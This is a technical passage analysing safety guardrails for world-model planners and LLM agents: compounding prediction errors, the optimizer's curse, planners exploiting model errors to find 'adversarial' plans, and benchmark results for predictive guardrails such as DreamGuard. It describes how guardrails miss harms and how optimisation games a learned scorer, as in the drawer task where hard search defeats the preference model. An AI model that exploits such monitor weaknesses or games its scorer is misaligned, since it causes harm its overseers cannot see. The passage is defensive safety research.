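| Empty (pouring is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

After calibration, both filters let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14 percent of 50 trials, close to the 12 percent target. They differed with the empty bottle, where the colour-only filter blocked 82 percent of harmless pours. It had blocked 86 percent of the harmful ones, so it treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as expected from the argument about fibers when two bottles look the same.

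Calibration therefore makes the filter refuse more often but does not restore the missing information. Before calibration, the colour-only filter would have accepted many pours from either bottle, and afterwards it refused most pours from both. This improves safety if stopping is harmless and frequent stops are acceptable. With a hot pan, where holding still is the danger, a filter that refuses more often is no safer unless its backup action is right. The touch sensor helped because it gave the full and empty bottles different latent states, which no threshold could do.

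## How wrong predictions become wrong costs

Even if the encoder keeps everything relevant to harm, the guardrail can still give a harmful plan a low cost if the world model's predictions are wrong. An early error in a rollout affects every later cost.

### How an error grows along a rollout

Let z(t) be the latent state that the encoder would compute at step t if the robot carried out the plan, and let ẑ(t) be the predicted one. The gap between them, g(t) = ‖ẑ(t) − z(t)‖, starts at zero because the rollout begins from a real observation. How far it can grow depends on the predictor's one-step error e and its sensitivity L. The one-step error is the largest error the predictor makes in a single step from a correct latent state. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which one step of prediction can multiply the distance between two latent states under the same action.

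At each step, the predictor starts from a state that is already off by g(t). It stretches this gap by at most L and adds a new error of at most e:

   g(t+1) ≤ L · g(t) + e

The gap is therefore at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps, the sum is

   g(H) ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

If the guardrail cost changes by at most K per unit of change in the latent state, the cost of the last predicted state is wrong by at most

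   K e (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

When L = 1, the bound is KHe. For the knife robot, suppose the latent state gives distances in metres and the one-step error is 0.02 metres. The cost max(0, 1 − d) changes by at most one unit per metre, so K = 1.

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.73 |

With L below 1, old errors shrink at each step and the accumulated error levels off. With L = 1.2, the bound exceeds 1 from the fourteenth step on, which makes it uninformative because this cost can never be higher than 1. The planner also adds up the costs of all steps, so their errors add up too. Over five steps with L = 1.2, they can shift the summed cost by up to 0.39, which the planner then multiplies by λ.

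Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the bound on the gap for systems with random outcomes as well. They also show that L can be the smaller of the learned model's sensitivity and the real system's, provided the one-step error is at most e for every state and action. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version for latent rollouts that uses the real system's sensitivity. This version requires the one-step error to stay below e on the states the rollouts visit, including imagined states that no test on recorded data would cover.

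Re-planning resets the gap between predicted and actual states to zero at every new observation, which is a good reason to keep rollouts short. But a short rollout misses harm that happens after it ends, such as when an arm is swinging too fast to stop in time.

### Worst cases and unknown constants

The gap reaches the bound only if every new error pushes in the same direction and the predictor stretches the gap by the full factor L at every step. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so this can happen. But in most rollouts some errors cancel and the gap stays smaller, so a large bound is not evidence of a large error.

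A small bound would be a guarantee, but engineers rarely know the numbers that go into it. Each is a maximum over every state and action the planner might consider, and tests give values only for the cases someone tried. In the first section's example, a single step added an error of 0.3 metres when the person turned. So e would have to be at least 0.3, and with L = 1.2 the five-step bound would be at least 2.2.

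K, the most the cost can change per unit of error in the predicted state, is 1 for the distance formula. But the guardrail computes the distance with a trained readout, which may be much more sensitive to such errors. A hard constraint has no finite K, since a millimetre can change a plan from permissible to forbidden, so the engineer has to compare the possible prediction error with the predicted distance from the limit.

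In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) tried to estimate the sensitivity of trained predictors. They ran the predictor for 20 steps from pairs of latent states and divided the final distance between the two by the initial distance. Their measure is the 95th percentile of this ratio. They then added a training term that penalises errors many steps ahead. On videos of moving digits, with no actions, the measure fell from 4.96 to 1.01 and the 20-step prediction error halved. On a simulated pendulum that the model controls, it fell only from 2.51 to 1.74, and on a cart with a pole it stayed at about 3.

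A ratio of 3 over 20 steps corresponds to a factor of about 1.06 per step, well below the 1.2 in the example but still above 1. A 95th percentile also leaves out the most sensitive pairs, which the bound has to include. Bhand and Joshi stress that their estimate certifies nothing. They also do not claim that lower sensitivity improves planning, and in their own pendulum test it went with worse planning. One possible reason is that a predictor can achieve low sensitivity by making different situations look alike.

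### Small average errors and large errors near harm

Engineers usually report a world model's average error, which can be small even when the errors that matter are large. Suppose they test the knife robot's predictor on 1,000 recorded steps. In 980 of them nobody is near the blade, and the predicted distance is off by 0.01 metres. In the other 20 a person is within reach, and it is off by 0.4 metres. The average error is about 0.018 metres, which seems to satisfy e = 0.02. But in the only steps where the guardrail matters, the predictor may give 1.2 metres when the real distance is 0.8.

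This pattern is likely in practice because careful operators keep blades away from people, so the training data contains few close encounters. People near a robot are also harder to predict than an empty counter. The training loss weights all steps equally, so it can fall when predictions improve on the 980 easy steps, even if they get worse on the other 20.

Averaging can also hide an error within a single prediction. *MEND* (2026) studies world models whose latent state is a grid, with a set of numbers for each patch of the image, and finds that prediction errors are local and become more concentrated as they grow. If a grid has 200 patches with an error of 0.01 in each, increasing the error to 1 in the patch containing a hand raises the average only from 0.010 to 0.015. The method in *MEND* locates suspicious patches and moves them towards values typical of real scenes. The corrected prediction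 is more plausible but may still be wrong about the hand, because a counter without a hand on it is also typical.

### Predicting where the model will fail

If errors are concentrated where data is scarce, engineers should be able to anticipate them. Hansen and Wang (2026) tested this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using a 350-million-parameter world model they trained on video from 200 simulated control tasks. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens, and they found three kinds. The encoder and decoder may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data. The predictor's forecast may hardly depend on the action, so that shuffling the actions barely changes it. And a long rollout may contain an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after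 a point.

They computed three warning signals, none of which needs labels:

- **Round-trip error:** how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again.
- **Instability:** how much the prediction still moves during the last steps in which the model refines it from noise.
- **Variation between seeds:** how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise.

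Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the usual amount of motion in the task. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in absolute value. Most errors occurred in rarely visited states, especially at the edges of the data.

Hansen and Wang improved planning by collecting more data from those regions. For each of ten tasks the model had never seen, they collected 50 trajectories, choosing actions with high round-trip error. Further training on this data raised the score of a planner using the model from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert policies or human players brought it to 0.362.

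Data from random actions improved the model's rollouts on these tasks from far worse than repeating the last frame to clearly better, yet the planner's score fell to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so some of the drop may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that predictions can improve greatly on average without improving on the states a planner visits.

These results are good evidence that many prediction errors are foreseeable, but weaker evidence for a guardrail, because Hansen and Wang measured image quality and task scores in simulation, and a correlation of 0.80 leaves room for confident errors in dangerous cases. Their method of collecting data would also be risky outside a simulator, because it carries out the actions whose results the model predicts worst. For the knife robot, these could be movements close to people. Not all prediction errors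 are due to scarce data, either. In the rice-pouring experiment, more colour images of identical opaque bottles would not have shown which ones were full.

### The cost of the average future

A predictor may be wrong simply because it gives one answer when several futures are possible. Suppose a person near the knife robot will stay 2 metres away with probability 0.95 and step to within 0.3 metres with probability 0.05. If training penalises the squared error, the best single prediction m minimises

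   0.95 (2 − m)² + 0.05 (0.3 − m)²

The minimum is at the mean, m = 0.95 · 2 + 0.05 · 0.3 = 1.915 metres. The guardrail cost at this distance is zero, even though the blade ends up 0.3 metres from the person one time in twenty. Averaging the costs of the two futures gives an expected cost of 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 0.7 = 0.035.

The cost of the expected state can differ from the expected cost because the cost is not a straight line; it is flat beyond one metre and rises as the distance falls below that. This cost is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the cost of the mean is never higher than the mean cost. Averaging distances before computing the cost can therefore make this guardrail too lenient, but never too strict.

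Averaging positions can also make the cost too high. If the person is equally likely to step 2 metres to the left or right of the blade, the average position is at the blade. The guardrail then gives the maximum cost to a plan that is safe in both futures. In latent space, the average may not correspond to any possible situation, and the guardrail's designers probably won't have tested the guardrail on such a state.

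Video prediction has the same problem. In slides for a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, LeCun (2019) describes the blurry output of a system trained to make a single prediction as "the average of all the possible futures". In one of his examples, a network predicting how towers of blocks will fall produces blurred shapes when the outcome is uncertain. Dawid and LeCun give the same explanation for images. A JEPA predicts a latent state instead of an image, so an engineer looking at the prediction sees no blur.

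### Variables for several futures

LeCun's remedy is the extra input to the predictor mentioned in the first section. He calls it a latent variable (it is separate from the latent state), and it represents whatever the present situation does not determine. In LeCun's (2022) example of a car approaching a fork, the variable has two values, one for each branch. During training, a regulariser limits how much information the variable can carry, so the predictor must still predict as much as possible from the present state. During planning, the system samples values of the variable, and the planner minimises either the average cost of the resulting rollouts or a combination of the cost's average and variance.

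For the person who might step forward, averaging gives the correct expected cost of 0.035, but this may not change the decision. In the first section, the detour added 3 units of task cost, and a weight of λ = 10 was enough to make the robot take it when the harm was certain. Here the weighted expected cost is only 0.35, so the planner takes the direct route. With this expected cost, the weight would have to be at least 86 for it to take the detour. If the planner minimises the worst cost instead, the penalty is 10 · 0.7 = 7, so the planner takes the detour.

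Either method works only if the rare future is among the samples. Ten independent samples miss a future with probability 0.05 about 60 percent of the time. For each plan it considers, the system needs 59 samples to have a 95 percent chance of including that future at least once, and about 3,000 if the future's probability is one in a thousand.

The number of futures also grows with the length of the rollout. If the variable has k possible values at each step, there are k^t rollouts after t steps, or 59,049 for three values and ten steps. LeCun suggests directed search and pruning, as in game-playing programs. A search that keeps only the most likely branches would discard the one in which the person steps forward. For games and other contests, LeCun wants the system to search for the values that make the cost highest, and a guardrail could use the same search to guard against accidents.

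LeCun also lists limited training data and limited model capacity as sources of uncertainty, and sampling does not correct for either. If the model assigns the step forward a probability of 1 percent when the true probability is 5 percent, the expected cost falls to 0.007. If no person in the training data ever stepped towards the blade, the predictor may not generate that future for any value of the variable, in which case even the worst-case cost will be zero.

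### Harm between two predicted steps

A guardrail can miss harm even if every predicted state is correct, because the total cost leaves out what happens between the predicted steps.

Suppose the knife robot predicts one state per second, and its arm moves the blade at 2.4 metres per second along a straight line that passes 0.5 metres from a person. At one predicted step the blade is 1.2 metres short of the line's closest point to the person, and at the next it is 1.2 metres past it. At both steps the blade is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 metres from the person, so the guardrail cost is zero. Halfway between the two steps the blade is actually 0.5 metres from the person, where the cost would be 0.5.

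A margin can cover the interval if engineers know how fast things move. If the distances at two successive steps are d₁ and d₂, the steps are Δ seconds apart and the distance changes by at most v metres per second, the distance in between is at least

   (d₁ + d₂ − vΔ) / 2

In the example this is (2.6 − 2.4) / 2 = 0.1 metres, so the guardrail should not treat the movement as safe. To guarantee one metre throughout, the average of the two distances would have to be 2.2 metres. With steps of a tenth of a second, an average of 1.12 metres would be enough, but the predictor would need ten times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step adds an error.

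Long intervals are attractive for planning, and LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels predict over longer periods and in less detail. A guardrail that works only at a high level would leave long gaps between the states it checks. A cost for the whole interval would avoid these gaps, but it would need training data on what happened throughout the interval, not just the states at either end.

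### Predictions written in words

Some guardrails for language-model agents use a second call to a language model to describe in words what a proposed action will lead to and which rules it might break. The guardrail then doesn't have to compute a distance from unlabelled numbers, and a person can check the prediction.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such predictions in two simulated environments, one with household tasks and one with digital office tasks that had limits on tools, files and the flow of information. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and were free to ignore it (advisory), and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on the prediction (enforced). If the check blocks an action, the agent has to revise it and submit it again. Four language models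 served as agents, and each normally made its own predictions. A separate test measured the prediction quality of seven models.

The office columns below give a score out of 100 for following the rules. The household columns give the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Office: none | Office: advisory | Office: enforced | Household: none | Household: advisory | Household: enforced |
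|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Enforced checks improved the safety scores of all four agents on office tasks, although GLM's task completion fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On household tasks, they improved only Gemini's safety score. Advisory predictions had no consistent effect. When agents requested advice in the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the change rarely turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

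Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the option to get a prediction in the advisory household runs, yet it scored 5.5 points lower than it did without the option. Predictions can't explain this drop, so either scores vary by several points from run to run or the offer of advice changed the agent's behaviour. Gemini's gain of almost 13 points on household tasks and GLM's gain of 10 on office tasks are harder to dismiss.

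The enforced checks multiplied the number of tokens per task by 6.31 in the office environment and by 3.15 in the household one.

### Missed risks and corrupted predictions

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave the predictors the start of a recorded run and asked whether a given later action would be risky. They measured accuracy, the share of answers that were correct, and recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flagged. When most cases are safe, accuracy can be high even if recall is low. Several models had markedly lower recall beyond the current action, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. However, Qwen-AgentWorld kept a fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly, and some recall curves for the household tasks recovered at later steps.

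For Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks, recall was lower at every later step than for the current action in all four test conditions. At the sixth step, with the full rules available, predicting the run step by step gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging the sixth action directly. The lower recall is consistent with errors accumulating along a rollout. However, the predictors also had to guess what the agent would do next, whereas a planner of LeCun's kind supplies the future actions itself. The decline may therefore overstate the problem for such a planner.

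The test also has a version of the gap between time steps, because each answer covers only one action. If an agent publishes private data at the third step and only acknowledges the result at the fourth, a correct forecast for the fourth step shows no risk.

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions in the enforced version and found that the safety benefits could survive. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the office safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. This corruption, like three of the other four, did not change the risky-or-safe verdict, so the check could still block risky actions. The result therefore shows that the agent did not need the explanation, but not that the prediction was useless.

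The fifth corruption also reversed the verdict. The safety score rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. With Gemini, safety was 100 and completion was 4.7. This is probably because the reversed check blocked most of the harmless actions, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

Replacing the prediction with the real result of trying the action in a copy of the environment raised Gemini's office safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower than with ordinary predictions. Even a correct forecast of the next step does not prevent a violation later in the run.

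### What readable predictions leave unsolved

A readable prediction can include a hazard and still receive a low risk score. In one of the household runs, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor included the live strip in its prediction but estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The check let the action through, and the run failed its safety test.

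In an office run, the predictor's readable output falsely indicated that filing a report would break no rule. When the agent filed it, the evaluation recorded a breach of an access rule.

Forecasts written in words help an engineer find out which part failed. In the kettle run, the description was adequate but the score was wrong, which would be much harder to tell from a list of unlabelled numbers. Putting a forecast in words does not make it more accurate or supply facts that the predictor lacks. Some of the agents also treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what they had already planned. This is less of a problem in LeCun's design, where the planner minimises the cost and cannot ignore it.

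### DreamGuard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) reports better results with a guardrail for language-model agents that predicts latent states. The guardrail compresses a run's history and the proposed action into a latent state, predicts the next one and computes two risk scores from it. One score estimates whether the action is hazardous now, and the other estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps before a hazard as partly risky, with higher values closer to the hazard. DreamGuard can therefore warn of later hazards by predicting only one step, so errors don't build up over a rollout.

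They trained and calibrated the system on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and kept the same thresholds for three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (held-out runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard also intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs. All the detection rates on that benchmark are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably contained 27 unsafe runs, of which DreamGuard missed one. The other benchmarks are a better guide to unfamiliar cases, and DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs on them. Conformal calibration set the thresholds from safe runs, so it limited false alarms but gave no guarantee about missed hazards. The limit on false alarms depended on new runs being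 exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the results on AgentDojo show how much the false alarm rate can change with a different kind of task.

DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per check. SafePred, a guardrail that predicts in words, took 7 to 20 seconds and flagged fewer unsafe runs than DreamGuard on all four benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues modelled their checks on SafePred. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9 percent and preserved 90.4 percent of task utility, the best combination among the guardrails that Lin and colleagues compared.

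They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. On ASSE-Security, scoring the current latent state instead of the predicted one left detection almost unchanged, at 76.1 percent, but raised false alarms from 9.8 to 25.4 percent. Prediction therefore improved this guardrail mainly by reducing false alarms. Without training on risk labels, detection fell to 64.1 percent, and the share of unsafe runs the guardrail stopped before the first hazard fell from 34.8 to 9.8 percent. As in the maze experiment, a latent state trained only to predict worked less well for judging danger than one trained on labelled hazards.

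## Why planning favours plans the model gets wrong

Engineers usually test a world model on recorded runs, but a planner uses the model to compute the costs of hundreds or thousands of candidate plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. That cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and the search cannot distinguish the two. The model is therefore more likely to greatly underestimate the cost of the plan the robot carries out than the cost of a recorded run.

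### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the best estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose three plans all have a true cost of zero, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is −0.85 on average, so the chosen plan's true cost is on average 0.85 higher than predicted. With 1,000 plans, the average gap is 3.24.

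Suppose the knife robot's errors in predicted distance have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If 1,000 movements all pass a person at 0.7 metres, the largest predicted distance is about 1.02 metres on average, which is far enough for the guardrail cost to be zero. A test that averaged over all 1,000 movements would still show a typical error of only 0.1 metres.

In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If one safe route is far better than every other option, small errors rarely change the choice.

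A search can also leave the region covered by the recorded data, and the model's errors tend to be larger outside it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The model predicted a cost of 4.75 for the expert's actions. The planner found a sequence with a lower predicted cost, 4.40, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) discusses the names researchers use for such effects, including "model exploitation" and "planner overfitting".

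### How one wrong score can decide the plan

Suppose 500 of the candidate plans would harm someone, and the guardrail has a 1 percent chance of scoring each one as safe, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so there is about a 99.3 percent chance that at least one passes.

Real errors are correlated, because the same encoder, predictor and cost function score every candidate, and similar movements usually get similar errors. Suppose the 500 plans fall into ten groups of 50, and all plans in a group share the same error. The chance that at least one plan passes drops to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent, but when one passes, the other 49 in its group pass too. A search that moves towards low-cost candidates finds such a group more easily than a single plan, and a new search from a similar situation is likely to find it again.

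The 1 percent figure also applies only if the candidates resemble the cases in which engineers measured it. They stop resembling those cases once the search moves towards plans whose costs the guardrail underestimates.

To be chosen, a harmful plan must also have the lowest total cost. Take a weight of λ = 1 and these two plans:

| Plan | Task cost | True guardrail cost | Predicted guardrail cost | True total | Predicted total |
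|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Safe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The planner chooses the harmful plan, and would do so for any predicted guardrail cost below 3. Because the predicted guardrail cost is above zero, a weight above 6 would reverse the choice, as would replacing the penalty with a hard constraint. Neither change would help if it were zero. Shielding, a separate check on the planned trajectory, has the same weakness if it relies on the same predictions.

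### Searching by sampling

The most common sampling planner for latent world models is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It works as follows.

1. Draw N action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Compute a rollout and a total predicted cost for each sequence.
3. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Move the distribution to the mean and spread of those K sequences.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations and return the final mean as the plan.

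*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses a standard setting of 300 sequences per iteration, of which 30 are kept, and 30 iterations, so one plan takes 9,000 rollouts. A related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), weights lower-cost sequences more heavily when it computes the mean.

Errors affect the choice in step 3. In early iterations the candidates differ widely, so differences in predicted cost mostly reflect real differences. Later the candidates are more alike, and model error accounts for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall, a task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. They executed 50 candidates from an iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their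 true costs at iteration 10, and 44 percent did at iteration 20.

Keeping 30 sequences instead of the single best gives some protection. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound on how far selection can mislead. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scoring error across the N candidates. If a planner selects the best K and weights them equally, then

   | true gain − predicted gain | ≤ σ √(N/K − 1)

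where the gain is the average improvement of the selected plans over all the candidates. Selecting 30 of 300 gives a bound of 3σ, while selecting only the best one gives 17.3σ. The bound covers a single round of selection, and CEM carries out thirty, each starting from the result of the last.

### Searching by gradient

A gradient-based planner starts from one action sequence, often a random one, and moves every action a little in the direction that lowers the total cost J:

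   a ← a − η ∇J(a)

Here η (eta) is the step size and ∇J(a) is the slope of the predicted cost. The planner repeats this update perhaps 300 times, which takes far fewer rollouts than CEM.

The predicted cost is the true cost plus an error e(a), so its slope is the true slope plus the slope of the error. A tiny error can still be steep. For example, e(a) = 0.01 sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A planner that follows the predicted slope could then respond mostly to the error.

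Training does little to prevent this, because the prediction loss penalises the size of the errors on recorded actions but not their slope. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing in ordinary training makes these slopes well behaved. They also suspect that the cost surface has many poor local minima and flat regions where the search gets stuck.

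### More planning, worse plans

Tian and colleagues planned with released world models and ran the current plan in a simulator after each iteration of a search. They call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator. Their adversarial rate measures how often a search ends in such a plan. It is the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan from at least one iteration solved in the simulator.

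In 148 Wall problems, planning with the world model DINO-WM found a plan that worked at some iteration for 122. The final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52 percent). The table also gives results for LeWM, a smaller JEPA, on moving a cube with a robot arm and on another two-room task.

| Task | Best success rate during search | After 30 iterations | Adversarial rate | After 30 iterations with the round-trip check |
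|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (DINO-WM) | 0.56 | 0.39 | 52% | 0.76 |
| Cube (LeWM) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 16% | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom (LeWM) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.81 |

On all three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200. But the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. After 60 iterations on Wall, the success rate had fallen to 0.28, and tripling the number of candidates brought no significant gain. This rate excludes problems that no iteration solved, so it misses some plans that succeed only in the model.

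The Wall result comes from a mistake in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both and its validation loss looked normal, but the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 percent, so the mistake accounted for most of the lost problems.

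Limiting actions to the range of the training data helped less. The rate fell to 37 percent on Wall and stayed at 16 percent on Cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose compares a plan with its own prediction. The models they study predict one latent state for every five actions. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner compares this estimate with the sum it actually planned and adds the squared difference to the cost. If the model predicts a movement that the planned actions would not normally produce, the plan becomes more expensive. (Hansen and Wang's round-trip error, by contrast, turns a predicted state into an image and back.)

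The network estimates only the sum because many sequences of five actions lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom it explained 96 percent of the variation in the sums, while a network that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their mean.

The check lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 10 percent and added 0.2 to 3.1 percent to planning time. With MPPI on JEPA-WM, a third world model, it raised success on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven had lost at least 14 percent of their solved problems. The check helped all seven, five of them significantly. The other six had lost at most 8 percent, and none of them gained significantly. In one, PushT with JEPA-WM, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

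The check has a narrower use for a guardrail, because it only tests whether the predicted movement fits the robot's own actions. If the model predicts the arm's movement correctly but wrongly predicts that the person will stand still, the predicted states can fit the actions perfectly even though the predicted distance between the blade and the person is wrong.

### Retraining on the planner's own proposals

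Another remedy is to train the model on the plans it gets wrong. Parthasarathy and colleagues let a gradient-based planner propose actions, executed them in a simulator, and added the outcomes to the training data, repeating this as the model changed. They also tried a method that needs no simulator. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, but still trains the model to predict the recorded next state.

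The table gives success rates in percent for Adam, a refined form of gradient descent. The first number in each cell is for a single plan and the second for repeated re-planning.

| Training of DINO-WM | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 / 76 | 24 / 68 | 10 / 80 |
| Planner's own proposals added | 52 / 76 | 14 / 88 | 18 / 80 |
| Altered states and actions added | 82 / 92 | 70 / 94 | 34 / 94 |

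With Adam, retraining on the planner's proposals gave one clear gain, 20 points on PointMaze with re-planning. Plain gradient descent also improved on Wall with re-planning, from 12 to 38 percent, but most other results barely changed or got worse. This is surprising because retraining did reduce the errors it targeted. The original model predicted the planner's trajectories worse than the expert's, but after retraining it predicted them better than the expert's on PushT and Wall. The retrained model may have new errors elsewhere that the next search finds, or steep errors may remain around the added trajectories even where the predictions on them are correct.

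Training on altered data worked much better. With re-planning, it let Adam match or exceed what CEM achieved on the original model, in about a tenth of the time. But it also teaches the model to predict the same outcome for slightly different states and actions. This could be a drawback for a guardrail if a small difference in the arm's path determines whether the blade touches someone.

### Searching near known behaviour, and a second readout

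A planner can also stay close to actions like those in the model's training data. *Back on Track* (2026) samples CEM's candidates near the action an existing policy would take. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, starts near actions proposed by a network trained on recorded runs, refines them using gradients, and limits them to the allowed range. A decoder estimates a physical description, such as positions, from the last two predicted latent states, and a second cost compares this estimate with the description of the goal. A plan therefore has to match the goal both in latent space and in this decoded form.

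Across four simulated tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8 percent of trials, against 77.5 percent for CEM on the same world model. Most of the gain probably came from the search itself, since in a smaller comparison CEM reached 77.0 percent, LEAP without the decoded cost 91.0 percent, and the full system 96.5 percent. A guardrail could likewise use two readouts, which would help if one of them is wrong about a latent state, but neither would detect a hand that the predicted state leaves out.

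### How well sampling planners withstand errors

Some evidence suggests that CEM is fairly robust. Parthasarathy and colleagues report that CEM's single-plan success with the original DINO-WM was 78 percent on PushT and 90 percent on PointMaze, far above Adam's. Tian and colleagues find an adversarial rate of zero for CEM on both tasks, and note that earlier work described it as comparatively robust to model error.

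A plausible reason is that an error confined to a tiny region of the action space rarely affects a random sample, and averaging over the 30 best-scoring sequences dilutes it further, while a gradient can lead straight into it. But comparing success rates does not isolate this effect, since gradient planners also get stuck in local minima. CEM's robustness also depends on the model. It lost no problems on PushT but half of them on Wall, and 47 percent with LeWM on Reacher, a task of steering a jointed arm.

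Stopping the search early and planning again also helps. The standard procedure for Wall ends each search after ten iterations, before the plans deteriorate. With this procedure, CEM solves 88 percent of the problems by its second plan.

### From task cost to guardrail cost

The experiments with DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM all measured a task cost, usually the distance to a goal. The planner also favours plans whose guardrail cost the model underestimates, because it minimises the task cost plus λ times the guardrail cost. An underestimate of 2 lowers the total by 2 if it is in the task cost, and by 2λ if it is in the guardrail cost.

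How much harm this causes depends on the available plans. If the safe route is also the quickest, the planner takes it whether or not the guardrail works. Designers add a guardrail mainly for cases where the harmful plan is a shortcut, such as swinging the knife past someone instead of around them. In those cases, the task cost steers the search towards harmful plans, and the planner favours the ones whose guardrail cost is too low, so the errors that matter most for safety are also the most likely to affect the chosen plan.

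The shape of the guardrail cost limits this pressure. For the knife robot, the cost cannot fall below zero, so once the predicted distance reaches a metre, a larger overestimate doesn't lower it further. But keeping a margin beyond a metre doesn't lower it either, and near that limit even a small error can cause harm. A cost based on distance to a goal can usually be lowered further.

Success rates measured with re-planning are also a poor guide to how well guardrails work, because re-planning lets a robot try again after missing its goal but can't undo an injury.

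Bakshi and Bose studied errors in the score itself, which are relevant because a guardrail's readout is usually a trained network. Their planner predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so only the scorer, a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of clips, could be wrong. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. A scorer trained on 300 human comparisons agreed with 97 percent of held-out labels, but when the planner searched hard for high-scoring plans, the drawer opened in none of 20 runs. The policy the search started from had opened it in all ten of its runs.

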